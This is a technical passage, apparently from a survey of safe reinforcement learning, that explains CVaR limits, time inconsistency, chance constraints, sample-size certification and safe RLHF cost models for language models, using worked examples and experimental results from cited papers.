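The CVaR estimates are rough because Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on only 20 runs. The worst 5% was a single run, so the estimated CVaR was the highest cost they observed. An event with a 1% chance per run fails to appear in 20 runs about 82% of the time. Such estimates are too low on average, so the benchmark may have missed some policies with dangerous tails.

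The number 18 also depends on how the researchers set the costs and budgets. A cost spike occurred whenever the combined size of the robot's observations exceeded a fixed threshold, which doesn't correspond to any particular physical hazard. The researchers also didn't vary the budgets. On the four-legged ant task, the budget was 3.4 and six of the seven algorithms had an average CVaR below 0.8, so few of their policies could have met the mean budget but failed on CVaR. The benchmark is good evidence that a mean budget can leave the tail uncontrolled in trained policies, but weak evidence of how often this would happen with real hazards.

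### Protection against a wrong model

The calculations above assume that the designer knows the probabilities, but CVaR also gives some protection when those probabilities are wrong. It equals the highest expected cost that an adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of each possible run by any factor from 0 to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary's best strategy is to multiply the probabilities of the worst fraction α of runs by 1/α, which brings their total to 1, and the rest by 0. The expected cost is then the average over the worst fraction α, which is CVaR.

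A limit of CVaR ≤ d therefore keeps the expected cost within d even if the true probabilities of bad runs are up to 1/α times as high as the model's. If the robot's designers limit CVaR to 0.2 at α = 0.05, the short route meets the limit exactly. Its expected number of collisions per trip then stays within 0.2 even if the true collision probability is 0.2, which is 20 times the model's 0.01.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) connected this result to the individual steps of a Markov decision process. Its adversary changes the transition probabilities, and the product of the changes along any run can't exceed 1/α. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make one transition in a run 20 times as likely, or two transitions about 4.5 times as likely each. Many earlier robust planning methods allowed the worst change at every step, which leads to much more cautious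 policies.

Chow and colleagues state that CVaR equals the worst expected cost this adversary can cause. In their statement, each change can depend only on the current state and the next one, but their proof allows any reweighting of whole runs, which may require changes that also depend on earlier states. If the adversary can use only the current and next states, CVaR can be higher than the worst expected cost. A limit on CVaR still protects against that adversary, but it may be stricter than necessary.

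Hau and colleagues describe entropic value at risk as a similar worst case, taken over all distributions whose KL divergence from the model's is at most ln(1/α). These distributions include every reweighting by factors of up to 1/α, so entropic value at risk is never below CVaR.

Neither measure covers events that the model gives zero probability, since any multiple of zero is zero. If a robot's model doesn't include ice, for example, a limit on CVaR gives no protection against skidding on it, however small α is. The result also doesn't cover bad runs whose probability the model understates by more than a factor of 1/α, or harms that the cost signal omits.

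Chow and colleagues tested robustness on a 64-by-53 grid map with 80 obstacles. Each move added 1 to the cost, hitting an obstacle added 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. On the original map, they planned one policy to minimize expected cost and another to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11. They then ran each policy 400 times on altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of shifting to a neighboring cell. The expected-cost policy failed on more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy on 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher.

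This is a large gain in safety for a small loss of efficiency. Hau and colleagues later proved, however, that the method Chow and colleagues used doesn't always find the best policy for CVaR. The experiment also used only one collision penalty, and a higher one might have made the first policy safer too. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because an obstacle that moves into a cell that was free on the original map causes collisions to which the model gave zero probability. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept its distance from obstacles to allow for random moves, which also helped when the map was wrong.

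## Computing and learning policies with low conditional value at risk

A limit on CVaR is useful only if a designer can find a policy that meets it. For expected return, the standard method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run. The expected return from a state is the average of the expected returns from the states that may follow, so the best action depends only on the values of those states. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of runs, can't be computed by averaging the CVaRs of the following states. The worst 5% of all runs may come mostly from one dangerous state and not at all from a harmless one, so how much a bad outcome in one state matters depends on the outcomes possible in other states.

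### Why a plan can change midway

Hau and colleagues give an example that can be calculated by hand. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and ends after one action. State 2 always returns 200, while state 1 offers three actions. The returns below reproduce the example's CVaR values at α = 0.5. CVaR here applies to returns, so higher is better.

| Action in state 1 | Return | CVaR of the whole run | CVaR once in state 1 |
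|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −600 (probability 0.25) or 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | −100 or 200, equally likely | 50 | −100 |

Before the run starts, the compromise is the best plan. The worst half of its runs consists of the quarter that return −100 and another quarter that return 200, for an average of 50. But once the agent is in state 1, the worst half of the compromise's remaining outcomes return −100, so the sure thing looks better. An agent that replans with the same α drops the compromise, and its CVaR over the whole run falls from 50 to 0.

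This problem is called time inconsistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given the history so far. The compromise is not time-consistent, so a designer could check a plan against a CVaR limit and then deploy an agent that replans and follows a different plan.

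### Risk over the whole run and risk at every step

Static CVaR applies to the total of a whole run. The alternative is nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step:

V(s) = c(s) + CVaR_α[V(next state)],

where c(s) is the cost in state s. Nested CVaR is time-consistent in the sense that *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) sets out: if two options cost the same now and one is no riskier from the next step onwards, it is no riskier overall. Ordinary dynamic programming then works.

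But the nested value can differ greatly from the CVaR of the total cost. Take two hazards at α = 0.05, where failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run:

| Hazard | Probability of failure | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of a fault, then a 5% chance that it causes failure | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Ten steps, each with a 0.1% chance of failure | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For the two-stage hazard, the worst 5% of outcomes after a fault are all failures, and the worst 5% of outcomes at the start are all faults. The nested value is therefore the same as if failure were certain. If the same 0.0025 risk came in a single step, the nested value would be only 0.05. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all stepwise risk measures likewise depend on more than the probabilities of the different totals.

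Nested CVaR isn't simply a stricter version of static CVaR. Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative because it allows for the worst at every step, which is true of the two-stage hazard. But a nested limit of 0.19 rules out that hazard and permits the ten small risks, which cause failure four times as often as the hazard and have a static CVaR above 0.19.

If costs are never negative, a static limit of d ensures that, for any x above d, the probability of a cost of at least x is at most αd/x. A nested limit of d guarantees only a bound of d/x in general, because the nested value is never below the expected cost. However, the nested limit keeps the expected cost within d even if the model understates the probability of bad transitions by a factor of up to 1/α at every step, whereas a static limit allows for that factor only once per run.

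*Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) points out that when a regulator limits the CVaR of a trading desk's end-of-day losses but the desk follows a time-consistent objective during the day, their objectives are incompatible.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to optimize static CVaR exactly. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which gives the CVaR of a run's total cost Z as the minimum of w + E[max(Z − w, 0)]/α over a threshold w. For a fixed w, the best policy minimizes the expected amount by which Z exceeds w. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem once the state includes w minus the cost so far. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for each w, and a search over w then finds the best one overall.

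Suppose the threshold w is 10, and the last leg of a trip offers either a certain cost of 3 or an even chance of 0 or 5. A robot with an accumulated cost of 7 should take the certain 3, which brings its total to 10, because the even chance would exceed the threshold by 2 half the time. If its accumulated cost is 10, it should take the even chance, which has an expected overshoot of 2.5, while the certain cost would overshoot by 3.

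This example also shows two weaknesses of static CVaR as a safety objective. At an accumulated cost of 2, neither option can reach the threshold, so the objective does not favor the lower-cost one, and the robot may take unnecessary costs after a good start. Above the threshold, the robot minimizes expected cost and no longer gives extra weight to extreme outcomes.

An agent that keeps the original threshold has no reason to change its plan. In Hau and colleagues' example, the threshold for the compromise is a return of 200. From state 1, the expected shortfall below 200 is 150 for the compromise and 200 for each of the other actions, so the agent keeps the compromise. Whether a plan counts as time-consistent therefore depends on how the agent formulates the remaining problem. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) makes this point about static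 risk measures in general.

Some problems don't need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that if the only decision is when to stop, and the payoff depends only on the state and time at that moment, then some optimal rule uses just the current state and time.

### The risk-level program and its counterexample

Accumulated cost can take a wide range of values, so the program may need a very large table. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 that changes during the run. The idea is plausible, since *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that, under technical conditions, static CVaR is time-consistent with a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time.

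The program starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy. An adversary divides a total weight of 1 among the possible next states, and a state that receives more weight also gets a higher risk level. The CVaR of the return is the lowest weighted average that the adversary can achieve. In the example, if the adversary gives weight u to state 1, the risk level there is also u, and the weighted average is

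u · CVaR_u(return from state 1) + (1 − u) · 200.

For the sure thing, the adversary's best choice is u = 1, which gives 0. For the gamble, it is u = 0.25, which also gives 0. For the compromise, the adversary can't get below 50. The correct procedure finds these minimums and picks the action with the highest one, which is the compromise.

The program of Chow and colleagues swaps the maximum and the minimum, so it picks the best action for each u before the adversary chooses u. At u = 0.25 it picks the sure thing, which gives 150, and at u = 1 it picks the gamble, which gives 300. The adversary's best choice is u = 0.5, where both actions give 100. The program therefore returns a CVaR of 100 and selects either action, though both have a true CVaR of 0. The error arises because a real agent can't change its action in response to the adversary.

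A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix the error, because it comes from the order of the two steps. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If the gamble's stakes rise from 600 to 10,000, the program still outputs 100, but the gamble's true CVaR is −2,350.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the program's value is never below the true CVaR of its policy's return, so a designer who relied on that value to check a safety limit could approve a policy that breaks the limit. Hau and colleagues list several papers that had adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

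The formula still correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar program finds the best policy for value at risk, because the formula for value at risk has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and the order of two maximums doesn't matter. A published version for entropic value at risk can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

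Godbout and Durand trace the failure to inconsistent risk levels. Suppose the program calculates a risk level of 0.5 in state 1 and therefore selects the sure thing there. Under that action, the worst half of all runs is exactly the runs that start in state 1, so the risk level there should be 1. But at level 1 the policy would choose the gamble. No risk level in state 1 is consistent with both the policy's action there and its true worst runs.

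Godbout and Durand also show that correcting the algorithm wouldn't be enough to produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting level. The best action in state 1 is the sure thing if the run starts at level 0.25, the compromise if it starts at 0.5, and the gamble if it starts at 0.75. In all three cases the risk level on reaching state 1 is 0.5, so no deterministic policy based only on the state and the current risk level can be optimal for all three. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

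### Repairing the accumulated-cost program

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) returns to accumulated cost and fixes two practical problems with the 2011 version. First, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the run, when it learns the overshoot. Second, in endless tasks, the program may converge to a value of zero in every state, because zero satisfies an equation with no reward at any step. Avoiding this requires starting from a restricted class of functions, which is hard to enforce with a neural network.

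The new version penalizes the agent for overshoot as it occurs. With a threshold of 10 and step costs of 7, 5 and 2, the penalties are 0, 2 and 2, which add up to the final overshoot of 4. This gives the agent feedback during the run without changing the best policy. Muni and colleagues prove that the program now converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess, and that each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

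Since the allowance is continuous, the program rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. If rewards are never positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, the resulting policy's CVaR is within

γΔ/((1−γ)α)

of the best possible. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and costs of at most 1 per step, keeping this error to 1 requires a spacing of about 0.0005. The grid then has about 400,000 values for every original state, or two million at α = 0.01. The actual error may be much smaller. Rounding the allowance down gives a lower bound on the best achievable CVaR of return, and rounding it up gives an upper bound, so a designer can run both versions and measure the gap.

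If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can use a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Q-learning converges to the solution on the grid with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Each observed step updates the estimates for every allowance on the grid. The same table works for all values of α, because α affects only the choice of starting threshold. The limitation that Godbout and Durand found in risk-level policies doesn't apply here.

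Muni and colleagues tested both methods on a small map where each move cost 1, entering a crater cost 10, and the robot sometimes moved in the wrong direction. With 5,000 grid values, smaller values of α led to longer routes that entered fewer craters. Q-learning converged after about 50,000 iterations and closely matched the planned policies, except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the best route changes. They haven't yet tested the method with neural networks.

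### Learning from rare bad runs

Most work with neural networks uses policy gradients instead, which adjust the policy's parameters according to the returns of sampled runs. The standard gradient for CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of those runs, which is one in a hundred at α = 0.01. The humanoid experiment with CPO used as few as 50 runs per update, so many updates of that size would contain no run from the worst 1%.

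*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further problems. Successful runs never contribute to the gradient, so the agent is slow to learn from success. The gradient also weights each bad run by how far its return falls below the best return in the tail, so it vanishes when all the worst runs have the same return. The delivery robot would have this second problem on the short route at α = 0.005. It hits someone on 1% of trips, so the worst 0.5% of trips all end in a collision with the same penalty, and a slightly lower collision rate wouldn't change CVaR.

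CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels below α, and VaR has a valid dynamic program that can use data from every run. They therefore add a gradient for this average to the usual CVaR gradient. The objective stays the same, but good runs now contribute to learning.

Luo and Delage compared methods on three tasks, training each method ten times with 20 runs per update. The standard gradient therefore used two of the 20 runs in each update at α = 0.1 and four at α = 0.2.

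| Task | α | Hazard | Standard CVaR gradient | With quantile gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | A cell on the short path with a random reward (standard deviation 30) | Failed to learn a reasonable policy | Quickly settled on the long path |
| Lunar lander | 0.2 | Random reward for landing on the right (standard deviation 100) | Slower to reach high returns | Nearly always landed on the left |
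| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | Random reward in one region at each step (standard deviation 10) | Learned slowly but mostly avoided the region | High return and avoided the region |

The strongest competing method in the maze was return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. It rewards each step for the change in total return up to a cap, much as Muni and colleagues penalize overshoot. It reached high returns but didn't find the long path in every training run, even though the researchers could give it the ideal cap, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

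These results show that better use of data helps, but the hazards in these experiments were easy to observe. An agent that entered the noisy area received a random reward every time, and α was never below 0.1. If the hazard were a rare collision, most 20-run batches would contain no examples of it, and reusing the data more efficiently wouldn't help. Another method samples high-risk conditions more often, but this requires some control over the environment's randomness, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a real street.

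The quantile method may also miss the best policy for static CVaR, because its policies depend only on the current state and not on the accumulated return. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

### What an error bound certifies

Suppose a program guarantees that a policy's CVaR of cost is within η of D, the lowest value any policy can achieve. If costs are never negative, the probability of a cost of x or more is then at most α(D + η)/x, for any x above D + η. When η is the grid error of Muni and colleagues, γΔ/((1−γ)α) for grid spacing Δ, it adds γΔ/((1−γ)x) to this bound, an amount that doesn't depend on α. At γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.0005, the grid error adds about 0.005 to the bound on the probability of a cost of 10 or more.

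The guarantee doesn't imply that D is acceptable, because if every available policy is dangerous, a policy close to the best one is dangerous too. To certify that a policy meets a budget d, a designer needs an upper bound on its CVaR of cost. The version of the program that rounds the allowance down provides this bound if the transition probabilities are correct.

Chow and colleagues gave explicit error bounds for their grid of risk levels, but these bound the distance to the dynamic program's solution, not to the best achievable CVaR. In the counterexample, the program's solution is 100, while the best achievable CVaR is 50.

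A designer can avoid relying on the program by running the finished policy many times and estimating its CVaR directly, but small values of α make this expensive. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, give a sample-size formula for a planning method that simulates possible futures. If the estimated CVaR meets the limit, the true CVaR exceeds it by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, given at least

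4 ln(2/δ)/(α²ε²)

samples for a single constraint. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 590,000 samples at α = 0.05 and 15 million at α = 0.01. The formula has no term for the length of a run, although longer runs can cost more, so it is safest to apply it only to total costs of at most 1. The samples also come from a model of the environment, so the certificate covers only the dangers that the model includes.

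## Limits on the probability of violation and on every state

A limit on CVaR still depends on an average, the one over the worst runs. When any violation counts as a failure, a designer can instead limit how often runs contain one. A chance constraint requires

P(the run violates the safety condition at any step) ≤ δ,

where δ is now the allowed probability of violation. A stricter constraint applies the limit again after every history the agent can reach, so that the rest of the run has to be acceptable from there on. The strictest allows no violation at any step, with probability 1. For a fixed safety condition, each of these implies the weaker ones. A policy that never violates the condition leaves no risk after any history, and a limit that holds after every history also holds at the start of the run.

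The delivery robot's collision probability on the short route is 0.01, so a chance constraint with δ = 0.005 lets it take that route on half its trips. If the same limit applies after every history, the robot can never take the short route, because its collision probability would exceed the limit once it was on the route. If the robot must never hit anyone, it has to take the long route, and if even that route carries a one-in-a-million risk, no policy is feasible.

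### Counting violations

Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance per run of a fault that causes 100 violations. The expected number of violations is 0.1, but the probability of any violation is 0.001. A chance constraint with δ = 0.01 permits this policy, while a limit of 0.01 on the expected count rejects it. Wachi and colleagues call the limit on the count a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, since every policy that meets the limit also meets the constraint. The limit is needlessly strict if the 100 violations are 100 time steps of one accident, but the count is the better measure if they are injuries to 100 people.

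A designer can also divide δ among the steps. For a run of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, an equal split allows a violation probability of 0.00001 per step. A limit of 0.01 at every step would allow a violation in nearly every run if the steps were independent.

The count remains popular because it is easier to learn from. Each step contributes to it separately, whereas a whole run gives only one yes-or-no answer, so in long tasks an algorithm gets a noisy estimate of how the policy affects the probability of a violation. As a compromise, Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the run into overlapping windows of consecutive steps and limit the expected number of windows containing a violation. One-step windows give a limit on the count, and a single window as long as the run gives the chance constraint.

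Every window length guarantees the chance constraint, but intermediate lengths can be stricter than the count. With ten-step windows, an isolated violation in the middle of a run falls into ten windows, so it counts ten times. The algorithm, however, uses the windows only to determine where the agent earns a bonus for safe behavior, and the size of the bonus depends on how often whole runs were safe. Chen and Paternain report that intermediate lengths gave better trade-offs between return and safety than either extreme on simulated tasks with a ball and a car.

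### Charging only for the first violation

A CMDP can express a chance constraint exactly if its state records whether the agent has already violated the safety condition. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) add two bits to the state. The first starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. The second equals 1 only at the step of that violation, and serves as the cost. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if it contains any violations and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of violation, which is 0.001 in the example with 100 violations.

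Cordiano and colleagues prove strong duality for this problem, so a penalty on the first violation can replace the constraint, as it can for other limits on expected cost. They discount the reward but not the violations, and add a third variable that stores γᵗ so that one dynamic program can handle both. In a task that never ends, a policy can meet the limit only if its risk of violation at each step falls toward zero. A policy with a constant 0.0001 chance of violation at each step will eventually violate the condition with probability 1.

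An optimal policy may also fail on runs where it could have succeeded. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely on at least 60% of runs while using little energy. Under the standard chance constraint, the robot often stayed near the start instead of trying to reach the target. In one environment, failed runs used an average of 0.96 units of energy, compared with 16.38 for successful ones.

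They leave the energy of failed runs out of the objective, which removes the reward for failing. Across four environments, this cut the energy used on successful runs by 1% to 24%. The target success rate was still 60%, so the change affected why the robot failed, not how often. This may be enough when a failure only wastes a trip, but if failure means hitting someone, δ itself has to be small.

### Certifying many policies with the same data

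A chance constraint can also limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget d, which is the same as limiting value at risk. The agent then has to track how much of the budget remains. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) tabulate the probability of exceeding the budget for each state, remaining budget and time. At the final step, the entry is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is an average over the possible next states. For example, if 3 units remain and the action costs 1, it is the average of the next states' entries for 2 remaining units.

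When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm samples each action in each state and replaces the average with the highest average consistent with the data. It also rounds costs up and the budget down. With high probability, the resulting certificate is at least as high as the true violation probability for every policy in the class at once. The designer can therefore search for the best certified policy without collecting new data for each candidate.

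For each action in each state, the number of samples is roughly

1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε is the permitted loss of return, compared with the best policy whose violation probability is below δ by a margin of at least ρ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.001, the first term is 4 million and the second is 100 million. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Since ρ can't exceed δ, certifying a small δ takes a lot of data. The result also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states, and that a solver can find the best certified policy, which may itself be a hard problem.

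Lu and Yi tested the method on a battery in a simulated power grid, allowing a 15% chance of exceeding an overload budget. They compared it with limiting the expected cost to 15% of that budget, which also keeps the chance of exceeding it to at most 15%, by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the certificates led to the best policy in the class in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method could not certify any policy even with 10,000. When the true probabilities were known, however, the expected-cost policy earned only 0.2% less, so the main benefit of the certificates in this test was that they needed fewer samples.

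### Using the mean and variance

Estimating a small probability directly is difficult because few runs contain a violation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead bound the probability using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. For any limit ℓ above μ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

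To prove it, let λ = ℓ − μ and choose any u ≥ 0. A run whose cost is ℓ or more has (cost − μ + u)² of at least (λ + u)², so by Markov's inequality the probability of such a run is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². Setting u = σ²/λ minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 25, the bound is 25/(25 + 400), or about 0.059. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives 0.2. No bound based on the mean and variance alone can be tighter for every distribution. To keep the bound below δ, the limit must be at least √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 7 for δ = 0.02 and about 100 for δ = 0.0001.

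Their algorithm, Canary, adds this requirement to CPO's update. CPO requires costs that sum over steps, but the variance depends on the square of the total cost. Canary therefore tracks the cost accumulated so far, y, and assigns each step of cost c an additional cost of c² + 2yc. For example, steps that cost 3 and 4 get additional costs of 9 and 40, which sum to 49, the square of the total cost of 7.

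Canary also inherits CPO's worst-case violation bound, with further factors of about 1/δ. The bound retains the factor 1/(1−γ)² that made CPO's bound so loose, and it does not account for errors in estimating costs from data. The experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), for which the bound is infinite.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on an ant with a limited battery, a point robot that must avoid hazards and a walk across a frozen lake. The allowed violation probability was 2%, and a training run met this limit if its average violation probability over the second half of training was no higher. The table compares Canary with a version of CPO that limits CVaR and one that estimates the violation probability directly.

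| Task | Method | Violation probability | Training runs that met the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Ant | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Ant | Direct estimate | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Point robot | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Point robot | Direct estimate | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
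| Frozen lake | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Frozen lake | Direct estimate | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, but the lowest return of the three methods. On the first two tasks, its return was only about 6% of an unconstrained algorithm's. With the point robot, the CVaR method was as reliable as Canary and had a higher average return.

Canary's policies for the ant and the point robot never satisfied the Cantelli constraint. Nearly all of them still met the 2% limit because the inequality was loose for their cost distributions, so their safety was observed in experiments rather than guaranteed by the inequality. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have understated the ant's violation probability by a factor of about two million.

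The method also depends on most runs having some cost. If a robot's only cost is a rare collision, Cantelli's inequality gives the exact collision probability, but estimates of the mean and variance still depend on the few runs with a collision.

### Limits after every history

All the constraints on whole runs allow safe runs to offset dangerous ones. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prevent this by limiting the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run after every reachable history. The limit depends only on the current state, so low costs earlier in the run don't raise it later. It also applies once the robot is outside a school, so quiet streets can't offset the danger there.

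This also rules out policies that meet an ordinary discounted limit but are certain to fail late in a run, because they would break the new limit as the failure approached. However, the constraint limits an expected cost, not a probability, and small risks can still add up. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.005, a constant failure probability of 0.00005 per step meets the limit after every history, but makes failure about 99% likely over 100,000 steps.

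Under this constraint, a good policy may also need to depend on past states. In an example adapted from Gan and Mandal, a robot enters a corridor from either a hospital ward or an empty warehouse, with equal probability. A risky shortcut in the corridor gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in the ward and 1 elsewhere. A policy based only on the current location can never use the shortcut, since the robot might have come from the ward. A policy that also takes the previous location into account can use the shortcut after the warehouse, for an expected return of γ/2.

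Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, even approximately, but allowing memory makes the problem easier. For each state, Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds the achievable pairs of future return and future cost by repeatedly removing pairs that exceed the limit or that no action can produce from the pairs left at the next states. During a run, the agent only has to remember its current target pair. For a fixed discount factor, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm needs known transition probabilities, and the published demonstration had only four states and five actions.

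### Limits at every step

A constraint can also require the cost of every step to stay below a threshold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this form includes constraints that set a budget for the total cost of every run. If costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining before that step.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses this idea to filter a trained policy's actions. The filter divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, lowers the resulting limit in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action that would exceed it. In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%.

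The guarantee assumes that the cost estimate is right and that every state has an acceptable fallback action. It covers only the cost, which in the merging task measures closeness to other vehicles rather than collisions. A hard limit on this proxy doesn't rule out collisions, and some still occurred.

Strict limits can also reduce return. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example with an expected-cost budget of 0.5, where the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A filter that enforces the limit on every run blocks one of those actions. *ProSh* presents this as a reason to limit expected cost instead, but a designer who needs every run to be safe would want that action blocked.

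### Two meanings of probabilistic safety

"Safe with 95% probability" can mean either that 95% of runs stay within a cost limit or that the designer is 95% confident that the average cost does. Suppose the limit is 5. Under the first meaning, the other 5% of runs can have any cost. Under the second, half of all runs may still have a cost of 10.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for its own guarantee. With high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy its method selects has an expected cost within budget, but individual runs of a policy may exceed the budget. The safety test in HC-RLHF, a training method for language models, also concerns average cost.

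Some guarantees involve both probabilities. For example, Lu and Yi's certificate might show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of runs exceed the budget. As with the earlier guarantees, raising the confidence takes little extra data, but lowering the 0.1% takes much more.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for every policy during training. If the first policy meets the chance constraint, then with high probability every later policy's probability of violation is at most δ plus a small error. Their formula requires at least 23 million runs per update for 95% confidence over 1,000 updates with a sampling error of 0.001. They also trained policies that worked on a real humanoid robot and a drone, but acknowledge that this implementation doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

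### How many clean trials a limit requires

A designer can also test a finished policy without knowing how it was trained. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the designer can set this expression to 0.05 and solve for p to get a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

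Certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the designer needs about 47,000 trials. The policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, it completes 30,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time.

A test designed for moderate probabilities can need far more data. Lu and Yi's second algorithm checks its final policy with a margin that doesn't shrink when failures are rare. To accept a policy at a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the algorithm would need more than 180 million runs, even if none of them failed.

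The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble actual use and that the designer tests only one policy. Suppose 20 policies each fail once in 10,000 runs on average. Each has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%, the designer would need about 60,000 failure-free trials for each policy.

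## Expected-cost and tail constraints in language model training

Researchers have extended several of these guarantees to language models, which are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. The language model is then trained to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and the whole response counts as one action, so the return of a run is a single score.

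A high average score limits harm only if harmful responses score badly. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human judgments that much of the later work uses, found no significant correlation between a helpfulness model's scores and whether the responses were safe. If such scores are the reward, the penalty L in the limit (ε + G)/L is about zero on average, so a bound on expected return does not limit the amount of harm.

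### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, scored helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators labeled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings went into a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels went into a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is. Its training loss for a pair of responses is

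−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂).

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response, C₂ is the cost of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sign s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, and trains the network to rank the pair. The other two make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses by pushing the costs of unsafe ones above it and the costs of safe ones below it.

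Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead, using a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the average is too high.

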